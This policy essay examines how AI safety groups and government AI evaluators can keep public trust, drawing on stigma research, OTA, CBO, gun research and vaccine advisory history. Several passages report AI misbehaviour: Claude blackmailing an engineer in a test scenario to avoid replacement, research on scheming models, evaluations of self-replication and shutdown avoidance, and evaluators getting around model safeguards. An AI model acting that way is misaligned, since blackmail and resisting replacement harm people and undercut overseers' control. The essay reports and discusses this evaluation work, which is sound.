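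Open data and published plans seem to have modest effects on public trust. Tom Rosman and colleagues (2022) found some gain in trust among 588 Germans, but the results were inconsistent, and openness did not offset the loss of trust caused by company funding. Tobias Wingen and colleagues (2020) found that learning how often psychology studies fail to replicate lowered people's trust in the field, and that hearing about its new transparency did not significantly restore that trust. Their samples may have been too small to detect a modest recovery.

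Almost none of these participants were opponents looking for faults, and they saw a description of open research but didn't check any. The experiments therefore test whether openness signals good character. They can't show how valuable it is to a hostile specialist who reruns the analysis, or to a senator whose staff ask that specialist for advice.

Scientists also differ in how much disagreement they regard as reasonable. Beebe and colleagues asked whether two equally well-informed experts could reasonably reach different conclusions from the same data. On a seven-point scale, astrophysicists averaged 4.8 and students 4.6, but climate scientists averaged 3.6. Climate scientists have good reasons to be impatient after years of bad arguments, but a sceptical student may think they are closed-minded.

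### What AI safety researchers can make checkable

AI safety researchers have already seen an honest disclosure used against them. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude model would blackmail an engineer in an invented scenario to avoid being replaced. One of the researchers said publicly that the team had tried hundreds of prompts before getting this behaviour, and David Sacks, then at the White House, used that admission to dismiss the work. His objection had some force, because the experiment showed that a model could behave this way, but many people took it as evidence of how often models do.

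Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute made a more careful version of the criticism that year. They compared research on scheming AI with 1970s studies that seemed to show apes using language, which relied on striking anecdotes and lacked proper controls. Preregistration, which means publishing a study's plan before running it, would address much of this criticism. An evaluator could state beforehand which prompts it will use, how many attempts it will make, what counts as bad behaviour and what result would be reassuring. It could still explore freely, as long as it labels that work as exploratory and reports how many attempts failed.

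Sharing data is harder in AI than in climate science. Companies retire old models, so outsiders may be unable to repeat a test. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, and some results would help criminals or rivals, the reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's evidence. An evaluator can partly solve this by publishing a cryptographic hash of its questions before testing, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. When the evaluator later releases the questions, anyone can confirm that it didn't alter them after seeing the results. It could also give a sceptical researcher the questions in confidence and invite them to publish their assessment.

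In a 2024 study similar to RAND's survey of experts, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, and weeks of discussion hardly changed either estimate. But the participants did identify evidence that would shift their views. One of the best questions was whether an evaluator such as METR would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Still, an evaluator that runs tests sceptics have said would shift their views is harder to accuse of choosing questions to suit its donors.

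METR already does some of this. When it expanded its task set in January 2026, it recalculated its estimates for older models and published the changes. In August it disclosed that attackers had stolen an access key for public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive (METR). A single public list of corrections, giving the date and size of each change, would let critics see whether METR's errors tend to exaggerate danger. The IPCC's best-known errors did exaggerate danger, which hurt it more than random mistakes would have.

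The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI has to the IPCC. Governments commissioned it after a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, chairs it. About 100 experts wrote the first full edition, published in January 2025, with advice from a panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. It summarizes the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and ways to reduce them, but recommends no policies. A second edition followed in February 2026, and *Time* reported that the United States had declined to back it.

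Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. This is slow and lets them soften the wording, but it also makes it awkward for a government to disown a sentence later. The International AI Safety Report leaves the final say over content to its writers, so it can come out every year and keep up with the technology, but governments can disown it more easily. Its writers also choose which studies to discuss without strict inclusion rules, and they don't grade the evidence on a scale like RAND's. They could adopt both practices without government approval, and a sceptic could then dispute a particular grade.

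The chair is a harder problem because Bengio signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and has campaigned for regulation since. He may do the job fairly, but the InterAcademy Council's warning about advocacy by IPCC leaders applies to him too. A co-chair who doubts that AI could escape human control would make the report harder to dismiss, particularly if both chairs had to sign it and could publish their disagreements in it.

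## How stigmatized organizations recover acceptance

Openness helps only with people who are willing to look, and some people see an organization as so fundamentally flawed that they won't read its reports. Most research on stigmatized organizations is about how they survive. Only a few studies follow organizations that lost their stigma, and the tactics that worked for them were often the opposite of those that help organizations survive.

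### Hiding, diluting and moving the work elsewhere

Men's bathhouses, where men meet for sex, survived by staying out of public arguments. Hudson and Okhuysen observed bathhouses and interviewed people for *Not with a Ten-Foot Pole*, and found that how owners shielded their customers and suppliers depended partly on how hostile the surroundings were. Bathhouses operated in big American cities for over a century, but New York and San Francisco ordered all of theirs to close when AIDS made gay sex a public issue in the 1980s (Augustine and Piazza, *Category Evolution under Conditions of Stigma*, 2021). Hiding works while few people care about the activity, so it is probably too late for AI safety groups to hide.

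Hiding can also create suspicion. *Stepping out of the Shadows* (Khessina, Reis and Verhaal, 2021) studied comments that medical marijuana customers posted online between 2008 and 2014. Customers worried less about sharing the stigma when sellers openly celebrated what they sold and when other customers discussed it in public. In Gies College of Business' *Taking down cannabis industry's smoke screen* (2023), Khessina advises cannabis firms against vague names because people will suspect the firms of wrongdoing. These customers already wanted the product, though, so the study can't show that openness wins over opponents.

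Some organizations dilute a stigma by doing other things as well. *Stigmatized Categories and Public Disapproval of Organizations* (Vergne, 2012) studied the global arms industry between 1996 and 2007 and found that arms makers drew less disapproval when they also worked in other industries. Boeing, for example, is one of the largest arms producers, but most people know it for airliners. However, mixing activities also weakens praise. Coefficient Giving, which pays for malaria prevention as well as AI safety, could use this tactic. But airliners offend hardly anyone, whereas funding immigration or criminal justice reform, as Coefficient Giving did under its old name, gives conservatives more to object to.

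Other arms makers left the industry. Durand and Vergne (2015), in *Asset divestment as a response to media attacks in stigmatized industries*, found that firms were more likely to sell their weapons businesses after the media attacked them or their peers.

American hospitals did much the same with abortion. After the Supreme Court legalized it nationwide in 1973, the number of hospitals performing abortions rose to 1,695 in 1976, then fell to 703 by 1996. Augustine and Piazza attribute the fall to outside pressure, objections from staff, and separate clinics where doctors could send patients. In 1974 the University of Arizona's medical centre stopped performing abortions in a deal that got the university $5.5 million to renovate its football stadium.

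Many of the clinics' founders had wanted to work outside hospitals, which they expected to treat women badly. But the move protected the hospitals and left the clinics exposed. In 1985, among providers that performed at least 400 abortions a year, 88% of clinics reported harassment, while 41% of hospitals reported outside pressure to cut back. By the mid-1980s, 80% of clinics had lost their insurance, and new cover often cost ten times as much. Patients who only wanted a smear test went elsewhere to avoid the pickets, so clinics that had offered general care ended up doing mostly abortions. Newspapers increasingly called any clinic that protesters attacked an "abortion clinic", whatever else it did.

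AI evaluation could go the same way if universities, standards bodies and companies leave the controversial tests to a few small non-profits. METR is an easier target than a university that tests AI models alongside many other projects. Keeping some of the work in large institutions would spread the risk, but only if those institutions resist pressure better than the hospitals did.

### Changing the critics' minds

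Thomas Cook opened a travel agency in London in 1861 and took working-class and lower-middle-class people on group tours. Upper-class Britons had thought of European travel as theirs. One newspaper called Cook a "modern Attila" and compared his customers to barbarian hordes. Hampel and Tracey's *How Organizations Move From Stigma to Legitimacy* uses 369 press articles and Cook's own magazine to explain how he won over the newspapers that had criticized him within two decades.

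Until about 1871 Cook mainly tried to show that his tours threatened nobody. He sold tickets and hotel coupons that let customers travel alone, as the wealthy did, and he made his groups smaller. He never apologized for his customers. He described his critics as a selfish minority, out of touch even with their own class, but avoided attacking the upper classes as a whole. The sneers became rarer, though few members of the elite dared to support him in public.

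Cook then began making himself useful to his critics. Newspapers printed the reports he sent them on passport rules, blocked roads in the Middle East and whether the Danube was open to passengers. He escorted the Archbishop of Canterbury to France for medical treatment. He also argued that his tours served the whole nation by educating Britons and promoting peace with their neighbours. By 1877 the firm was arranging travel for Queen Victoria's grandson.

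Thomas Cook, the Victorian travel agent, endured years of insults, and reassured the elite partly by accepting the class system that had excluded his customers. Hampel and Tracey studied only one firm, and cheaper railway travel might have made tourism respectable without him. But newspapers relied on Cook's information before they praised him, which suggests that being useful helped him gain acceptance. An organization that evaluates AI models could try something similar by warning Republican governors when new models become able to break into the kinds of computer systems their states use. A governor who finds the warnings useful may keep reading them without ever liking the evaluator.

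Mixed martial arts promoters used their stigma instead of denying it. In the 1990s they advertised fights with no rules, and Senator John McCain called the sport "human cockfighting." Helms and Patterson (2014), in *Eliciting Acceptance for 'Illicit' Organizations*, found that critics objected to the fights' appearance, lawlessness and injuries. The promoters used the insults to attract fans and as an opening to correct critics, and they dropped their most offensive practices. According to Hampel and Tracey, this weakened the stigma but did not remove it.

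A campaign group could adopt the word "doomer" in the same way, since the insult would bring it attention and perhaps recruits. An evaluator would be foolish to do so, because it needs people who dislike doomers to read its work. Stigma can also unsettle an organization's own staff. Tracey and Phillips, in *Managing the consequences of organizational stigmatization*, describe how hostility to Keystone's work with migrants caused an identity crisis within the organization, which its leaders had to resolve.

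The medical cannabis industry shifted public debate about the drug toward medicine. *Waiting to Inhale* (Lashley and Pollock, 2020) describes how activists linked it to healing and patients' rights, beginning with people dying of AIDS. A television advert with a cancer patient's wife helped persuade Californians to legalize medical marijuana in 1996, according to Kettlewell's *From Demon Weed to Wellness Darling*. Sellers replaced "user" with "patient" and "toking" with "medicating", and made their shops look like doctors' offices. In 1989 more than 80% of Americans opposed legalization, and some thirty years later more than two-thirds supported it.

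The industry wasn't responsible for all of that change. Its new image was also partly false, since some sellers still bought from the black market or served people who only wanted to get high. Lashley and Pollock think many had to do so to survive. A similar gap between image and conduct would be far more dangerous for an organization whose work depends on people believing its reports.

Finnish organic farmers shed their stigma by shifting it onto biodynamic farmers. Early organic farming in Finland owed a lot to biodynamic farming, which follows the teachings of Rudolf Steiner, uses special herbal preparations and often plants by the phases of the moon. In 1979 organic farmers founded a separate organization, and over time they presented their methods as closer to ordinary farming. *The dynamics of (de)stigmatisation* (Siltaoja, Lähdesmäki et al., 2020) calls this stigma diversion, because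 the biodynamic farmers were left with the bad name. Finland had about forty organic farms in the mid-1980s and 671 in 1990, when the government began paying farmers to convert. Organic farming covered 13% of cultivated land by 2018. The subsidies probably explain much of this growth, although the government might not have offered them if organic farming had still been associated with biodynamic practices.

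### Where recovery failed

American tobacco companies had more money than any of these organizations and tried nearly everything. *Discursive Struggles and Contested Stigma Extensions* (Aranda, Vaara and colleagues, 2025) analysed media coverage of the industry from 1980 to 2016. The argument was first about whether smoking caused harm, from 1993 about who was responsible, and from 2011 about new norms. The companies and their allies fought at every stage, which slowed the spread of the stigma but did not stop it.

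Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, also tried dilution by buying food companies. In 2003 it renamed itself Altria. Elizabeth Smith and Ruth Malone reported that year, based on the company's internal documents, that it had hoped to escape the taint of tobacco. It kept selling cigarettes, and newspapers still explained that Altria was Philip Morris.

Hampel and Tracey exclude tobacco from their account of recovery because the medical evidence of harm is overwhelming. Critics also accuse AI safety groups of harm, such as frightening people and protecting big companies from competition. These claims are more open to dispute than the link between smoking and lung cancer, so the groups have a better chance of regaining acceptance than tobacco companies do, provided the claims turn out to be wrong.

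### Stigma by association

People can lose work because of whom they once knew. In the early 1950s Hollywood blacklisted about 300 people as suspected communists. Elizabeth Pontikes, Giacomo Negro and Hayagreeva Rao studied artists who were not on the list. Having worked with someone on it reduced an artist's chance of finding work by 13%, even if they had worked together before the list existed, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2010). The drop was 20% for actors who had worked with a blacklisted writer. Fame gave little protection. The drop was 16% for artists who had appeared in a top-ten film, compared with 10% for similar artists in less successful films and 9% for Oscar winners.

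An AI safety group can't undo its past associations either, so cutting a tie now may help less than it hopes. One critic of the July letter brought up a talk that an organizer gave at an effective altruism conference ten years earlier.

Acceptance can also spread from one organization to another, but only if they share the feature that won it. Between 2000 and 2015, many American states legalized medical marijuana, which drew attention to the idea that people could use it safely. Aranda, Conti and Wezel (2021) found in *Distinct but not apart* that this improved the alcohol industry's image but not the tobacco industry's. By the same logic, Trump's accord with the AI companies, which includes outside audits, could help evaluators but is unlikely to help groups that want to halt AI development.

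### Effective altruism after Bankman-Fried

The effective altruism movement's worst stigma began with the fraud of one donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, but critics soon treated it as evidence about the whole movement. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, had encouraged Bankman-Fried, then a student, to earn a fortune and give it away. In a 2022 interview, Bankman-Fried defended repeatedly taking a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the good in the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Critics could therefore argue that the fraud followed from the philosophy. *Time* reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned the movement's leaders about him years before FTX collapsed. MacAskill condemned the fraud and pointed to passages in his books that warn against harming people for a greater good.

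Several groups gave money back. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, said it would return $1.25 million, and Effective Ventures, which then housed several of the movement's main organizations, agreed to repay about $27 million.

Other complaints are about who belongs to the movement. The 2024 survey that showed its members lean left also found that 68.8% were male, 75% were white, and their average age was 32, according to Forlini. Most are also highly educated, so critics can easily portray them as an out-of-touch elite. A movement's makeup affects which dangers it notices and whose objections it hears, though not whether AI is dangerous. Groups could partly answer the complaint by hiring people such as former insurance regulators and police chiefs. Like Cook, they could change how they operate without apologizing for the people they already have.

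Most Americans had never heard of effective altruism before 2026, so many of them first learned of it from officials attacking it. Forlini reports that anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown after the attacks began, and that 63% of Americans in a *Politico* poll said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Officials may therefore have damaged the movement's reputation without making its main fear less common, though a national figure could hide a decline among Republicans.

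### New names

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, saying it now worked with many donors besides its original funders, Moskovitz and Tuna. The change came a month after Sacks and Kwon had attacked AI safety advocates, but organizations usually plan a new name for much longer than that. The new name does make it harder for newcomers to connect the funder with earlier criticism. Unlike Philip Morris, though, the funder gave a reason that matched a real change in its work. It also announced the old and new names together and kept publishing its grants.

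Britain's AI institute replaced "safety" in its name with "security", which resembles Cook's appeal to the national interest because conservatives and liberals both want a secure country. The change was fairly honest because ministers also said the institute would stop emphasizing bias and free speech, though this was a loss for people who care about those issues. The word "security" also suggests foreign enemies and secrecy, which could make it harder to argue for agreements with China or for publishing test results.

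Nobody has shown that the new names increased trust. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing Republicans the same finding, attributed to an "AI Safety Institute" for some and an "AI Security Institute" for others, and asking whether they believe it. An independent group that adopts the word "security" should expect questions about whether its work has changed. If it still studies how AI might escape human control, it should say so on its homepage.

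### When distancing is honest, and what exposure costs

In a 2025 interview with *Wired*, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said she was no expert on effective altruism and did not identify with the term. She is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and had recently joined Anthropic. Within days, a writer on the movement's online forum had listed these and other ties and accused the company of not being candid. Her statement may be true, since people can reject a label that suits their friends and relatives, but it did not address the ties that concerned her critics.

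The Finnish organic farmers could honestly distance themselves from biodynamic farming because they rejected Steiner's philosophy and didn't plant by the moon. Scientists who fear AI and have no connection with effective altruism can honestly say they have none. A group whose founders met through the movement is in a harder position. It could say, for example, "We don't consider ourselves an effective altruist organization, but two of our founders came from the movement and a third of our money comes from Coefficient Giving." The statement is honest if someone who relied on it would not feel misled after reading the group's donor list and staff CVs.

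Distancing can also harm those who keep the label. If every AI safety group disowns effective altruism, charities that hand out malaria nets may be left with the stigma, as the biodynamic farmers were. Critics could take the departures as proof that the label deserved its reputation.

Even a public tie can look concealed. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which relied heavily on Open Philanthropy funding, was paying the salaries of people who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy had published its grants, and Horizon denied steering its fellows towards any policy. But many readers first heard of the arrangement from an article about a billionaire's influence in Washington. Humans First had the same problem in 2026.

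The likelihood ratio used earlier for warnings also shows why exposure does so much damage to credibility. Suppose a Senate aide thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI group is a front for its funder. The aide expects a front to hide the funding 80% of the time and an honest group to carelessly omit it 10% of the time. If the aide learns of the funding from a journalist, the chance that the group is a front rises from 10% to 47%. If the group had disclosed it at their first meeting, the chance would have fallen to about 2%.

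These numbers are invented, and they assume that the aide objects to front groups rather than to effective altruism itself. Some officials object to any link with the movement, and a group that discloses its link will lose them immediately. A group that hides the link may keep them for a while, but opponents are already searching grant databases and old conference programmes. Aides who would have accepted the link may also leave when they learn it was hidden.

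## What happens when governments turn against their own experts

Private groups can choose their funders and decide how much to disclose. Public expert bodies have less control, because politicians can close them, cut their budgets or replace their members. Many try to protect themselves by staying neutral, but the American record on technology advice, gun research and vaccines suggests that neutrality is not enough.

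### Two neutral offices with different fates

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. Six Democrats and six Republicans sat on the OTA's board, but in its early years Republicans suspected the office of working for Edward Kennedy, the Democratic senator who had championed it. Its second director, Russell Peterson, wanted the office to choose its own subjects. Congress disliked this, and Peterson lasted less than a year, according to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019).

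John Gibbons, who took over in 1979, kept the office out of controversy by focusing it on serving Congress. Its reports responded to committee requests and set out policy options without recommending one. In 1991 a joint project of the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution found that members of both parties considered the office highly credible, largely because it avoided firm stands.

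Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, links how experts behave to the structure of the institution they serve. The Office of Technology Assessment answered to many committees, with members of both parties, and any of them could hurt it. Neutrality was therefore its safest strategy, whatever its staff privately believed. An adviser who works for one president has much more reason to be loyal to that president.

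Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 and promised to cut Congress's spending. In 1995 they closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which cost about $22 million a year and had produced nearly 800 reports, by the count in The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment be privatized?* Some conservatives resented OTA reports from the 1980s that cast doubt on Ronald Reagan's missile defence plans, and many members complained that studies took too long. Supporters of the closure also argued that Congress could get technical advice elsewhere. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, tried unsuccessfully to save the office.

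Members of Congress liked OTA's reports, but they could pass any law without one. Bimber wrote that OTA's contribution was "not as well formalized or institutionalized as that of its sibling agencies". Every couple of years a few lawmakers try to bring the office back, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, now does some of OTA's work and set up a technology assessment team in 2019.

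The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is also neutral, and it survived. Congress created it in 1974 after a long fight with the White House over control of the budget. It makes no policy recommendations, and it has upset presidents of both parties. Brookings' *40th anniversary of the Congressional Budget Office* lists its analyses of Jimmy Carter's energy plan, Reagan's budget and Bill Clinton's health plan among those that distressed political leaders. It argues that good work and bipartisan support did not by themselves guarantee CBO's survival, and gives OTA as the counterexample.

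Newt Gingrich, who was Speaker of the House when OTA closed, argued the same year that CBO should be cleaned out too. But according to The Monkey Cage's *The Trump administration detests the Congressional Budget Office* (2017), Congress found the office useful because it strengthens Congress in its battles with the president. CBO must produce a cost estimate for nearly every bill that a committee approves. Without CBO, members would have to rely on the president's budget office or estimate costs themselves.

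In 2025 the White House and Republican leaders disputed CBO's estimates for their tax and spending bill, saying the economy would grow faster than CBO projected, according to PBS's *What is the CBO?* O'Rourke's (2025) *How a 'Nonpartisan' Government Budget Office May Be Misleading Lawmakers on Spending* reported complaints from lawmakers and policy experts that CBO had a long history of inaccuracy and bias. Congress can keep an expert office and still ignore its numbers, as Senate Republicans did when they eventually used a different baseline that counted the extension of expiring tax cuts as costing almost nothing.

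### Gun research after 1996

In 1993 researchers funded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that people with a gun at home were 2.7 times as likely to be murdered there as similar people without one. The National Rifle Association then campaigned to close the CDC's injury centre. The association had some grounds for calling the centre biased, because Mark Rosenberg, a senior official there, told the *Washington Post* in 1994 that Americans should come to see guns as they saw cigarettes, as "dirty, deadly and banned".

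Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, added a sentence to the 1996 spending bill that barred the centre from using its money to "advocate or promote gun control". Congress also cut $2.6 million from the centre's budget, the same amount it had spent on gun research the year before.

The amendment did not ban research, and the gun industry's trade association has pointed out that the CDC never completely stopped it, according to TheBlaze's *Congress spending deal includes millions for the feds to research gun violence*. But officials had seen the consequences of one unwelcome study and had no clear line between research and advocacy to rely on. Mayors Against Illegal Guns, a campaign group, calculated that the CDC's spending on preventing gun injuries fell by 96% over the following decade and a half. In 2017 David Stark and Nigam Shah estimated that gun violence received 1.6%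 of the federal research money expected from its death toll.

Dickey and Rosenberg, once enemies, became friends. In 2012, days after a gunman killed 12 people in a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, they wrote together in the *Washington Post* that the government should pay for research on preventing gun deaths without infringing the rights of gun owners. Dickey liked to compare guns with cars, pointing out that engineers had reduced head-on collisions by putting barriers between lanes, without anyone banning cars.

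Few people were better placed than Dickey to make such an unexpected statement, but Congress did not restore the money for another seven years. In 2018, after a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Republicans agreed to clarify that they had never prohibited gun research, but not to repeal the amendment, according to Pacific Standard. Democrats took control of the House the next January and asked for $50 million. They got half, to be shared by the CDC and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and Trump signed it into law in December 2019, according to Marketplace's *Congress is funding gun violence research again* (2020). Votes in Congress probably mattered more than Dickey's change of mind, though he had made it easier for Republicans to accept the deal.

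The money is still insecure. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would remove all $25 million, according to *House Republicans advance bill to defund critical gun violence prevention programs* (2026), a statement from the gun control group Giffords. The committee had tried this a year earlier, but Senate appropriators kept the money with support from both parties. The final law for 2026 also kept the Dickey Amendment, and the House committee listed this among its achievements.

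Gun violence researchers now have more defenders. In a letter published by the neurosurgeons' association AANS, medical groups asked Congress to raise funding for their research to $35 million at the CDC and $25 million at the NIH for 2026. Researchers also have other sources of money. In 2017, California opened a state-funded centre at the University of California, Davis, under Garen Wintemute, an emergency doctor who had spent more than $1 million of his own money to keep his research going. RAND's gun policy project also began while federal money was scarce. But private donors and one state could not replace two decades of lost federal funding, and researchers who might have entered the field in those years chose other subjects.

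### Vaccine advice after June 2025

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends to the CDC who should receive which vaccines, had much firmer legal support than OTA. Most insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends once the CDC agrees, and a federal programme uses its list to supply free vaccines to children. But the health secretary chooses its members. On 9 June 2025 Trump's health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17. He named eight replacements two days later.

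Kennedy said that the old members had too many ties to drug companies and that only replacing them all would restore public confidence. Members already had to disclose such ties and abstain from related votes, but Kennedy was right that confidence needed restoring. In 2020, 90% of Republicans trusted the CDC for information on the coronavirus, according to KFF, a health research organization. Three years later, only 40% trusted it on vaccines.

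In January 2026 the CDC cut the list of diseases it recommends vaccinating every child against to 11, down from 17, according to CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes*. In March a federal judge in Boston temporarily blocked changes to the vaccine schedule.

Other organizations had started building substitutes by then. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, had launched the Vaccine Integrity Project in April 2025, and the project began reviewing the vaccine evidence that the federal committee used to review. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) published its own childhood schedule that August, which differed from the CDC's on Covid-19 vaccines for young children. In September, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance to issue joint recommendations. The main association of health insurers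 promised to keep covering every vaccine on the old federal list until the end of 2026, so families did not immediately lose access.

The table gives the share of each party's supporters who trusted the CDC at least a fair amount on vaccines. The figures are KFF's, taken from TechTarget, the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary*, and KFF (2026).

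| Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 88% | 40% | 48 |
| April 2025, before the dismissals | 70% | 51% | 19 |
| January 2026, after the schedule changed | 55% | 43% | 12 |

Democrats' trust in the CDC had fallen 18 points before Kennedy dismissed anyone, so the dismissals can explain only part of the decline. Republicans trusted the CDC more after Kennedy took office, but most of that gain had disappeared by January 2026. The gap in trust between the parties is smaller than in 2023 mainly because Democrats trust the agency less.

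In a 2026 Harvard poll, 80% of Republicans and 14% of Democrats approved of the federal health agencies' actions since the start of Trump's second term, according to PBS's *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations*. But people can evidently approve of Kennedy's officials without believing what their agencies say about a vaccine. A government that takes over an expert body to please its own supporters may lose the other party's trust without gaining much from its own.

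### Whom the substitutes persuaded

The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) seems to have kept some trust among both Democrats and Republicans. In March 2026, 35% of Americans had more confidence in the AAP's vaccine guidelines than in the CDC's, 23% had equal confidence in both, and only 8% had more confidence in the CDC's, according to CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines*. Roughly three in ten American adults call themselves Republicans, so even if everyone who preferred the CDC's guidelines were a Republican, they would make up only about a quarter of Republicans. The other Republicans don't necessarily trust the AAP, since 16% of the public had confidence in neither body.

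The AAP was founded in 1930 and most parents have met one of its members, so it already had some trust. The state alliances are new, and politicians created them. All four governors in the West Coast Health Alliance are Democrats, as were the fifteen who formed a wider public health alliance in October 2025. A Republican parent in Oregon has reason to see the alliance's advice as the other party's advice, even where it repeats what the CDC recommended for years under presidents of both parties.

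Evidence on the new rival authorities is thin, but they do not seem to have raised trust in general. Between 2025 and 2026, trust in state health agencies fell from 80% to 66% and trust in local ones from 82% to 70%, according to the de Beaumont Foundation's *Trust in CDC falls*. Both are still trusted far more than the CDC, which is at 50%. The new authorities have mostly preserved good advice for people who were looking for it. That matters a lot during a measles outbreak, but nobody has shown that they won back people who had already stopped listening.

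### Why some expert work survives

CBO's best protection is its constituency, the people and institutions that depend on its work and will defend it. Brookings' *The Congressional Budget Office at middle age* credits CBO's influence partly to the budget committees, which realized that a credible office was in their own interest. The NIH has an even larger constituency because it pays for research at universities and hospitals across the country. Trump proposed cutting its 2026 budget by nearly 40%, but a Republican Congress raised it by about 1%, according to COSSA's *FY 2026 Final LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). OTA's readers praised its work but did not depend on it in the same way.

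A legal footing also helps, but how much depends partly on who can remove the experts. The law gave the vaccine committee's recommendations great force but let one official replace all its members. The leaders of the two houses of Congress appoint CBO's director for a four-year term, and a president can't remove the director.

Expert work is also safer when several institutions do it. Gun researchers kept working at universities and at RAND, and the AAP could publish a vaccine schedule within weeks of the committee's purge because it already had a panel of specialists. Spreading the work across institutions does not guarantee that people will trust it, though, and substitutes that all belong to one party may deepen the division.

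These lessons come from a few famous American fights. CBO and OTA differed in ways other than usefulness, and a fair test would include the many expert bodies that politicians have never attacked. Elected governments are entitled to change their advisers and spend less on advice. Their actions are more objectionable when they suppress findings, or keep a trusted organization's name while replacing the people and methods that earned the trust.

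### The American and British AI institutes in late 2026

The American body that tests AI models changed its name again in autumn 2026, after Trump told agencies to use his preferred term for AI. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The details below about its condition come mostly from *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

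| | American centre | British AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Position in government | Commerce Department | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| Money | $10 million a year | About eight times as much |
| Leadership | No permanent head | A permanent director |
| Public test results | Stopped by August 2026 | Continuing |
| Power over companies | None | None |

In April 2026 the American centre hired a director who was gone within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money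 and attention.

Both could happen, but Bimber's account of OTA supports the critics more. Experts who answer to one politician have less reason to stay neutral than experts who answer to many. The White House has also kept its rules for testing AI models out of public view since completing them in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). If the centre starts publishing again under White House supervision, the CDC's experience suggests that Democrats will discount its results and Republicans won't necessarily believe them more.

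The centre has defenders. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money, and members of Congress wanted to know why its reports had stopped. In June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, to write the centre into law and authorize $20 million a year until 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. A company that the centre tests is an awkward defender, because it may prefer a government tester that reassures customers to one that finds problems. Members of Congress from both parties are better defenders, but they can't defend the centre's reports without seeing them.

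Congress could use the bill to avoid the vaccine committee's weakness. It could give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish its results by a deadline and send them to both parties' committee leaders at the same time, much as OTA delivered its reports to Congress and the public together. It could also require federal agencies to have a test report before they buy an AI model, so that every department would need the centre's work as every committee needs CBO's.

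The British institute has fared better. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, founded it in 2023, and two Labour prime ministers have kept it. Its director, Henry de Zoete, was Sunak's adviser on AI. It employs more than a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he abolished the science department that housed the institute and moved the institute to the centre of government, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

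The move showed how little legal protection the institute has, since a prime minister who can promote it in one reshuffle can close it in the next. It also ties the institute to Burnham. Until September its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). On 30 November, the day he called for an international agreement on AI, Burnham asked the institute to publish a letter it had written to him about the growing risks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Even if the letter is sound, a voter who dislikes Burnham first met the institute's findings as support for his policy.

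Parliament is the obvious second client, and the institute has neglected it. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete in September that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request to meet MPs, then offered a date when they would be away. Regularly briefing committees with members from every party would give the institute more defenders under the next government.

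Some members of the House of Lords want to give the institute legal powers. In June 2026 one peer noted that the institute had found ways round the safeguards on two Anthropic models before their launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The peer asked for a power to delay or block dangerous models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Such a power would make the institute harder to ignore, but it would also turn the institute into a regulator. Companies would then be its opponents, and might show it less than they now do voluntarily. A law could protect the institute's existence and its right to publish without giving it a veto. A separate regulator could hold the veto and use the institute's results.

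AI safety groups can help keep testing going in several places. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, which could sustain testing if the American centre failed. States could also set up their own testing programmes. If only California and New York do so, Republicans may view the results much as they view the West Coast Health Alliance, so groups that support state programmes should seek a first partner in a state such as Texas or Utah.

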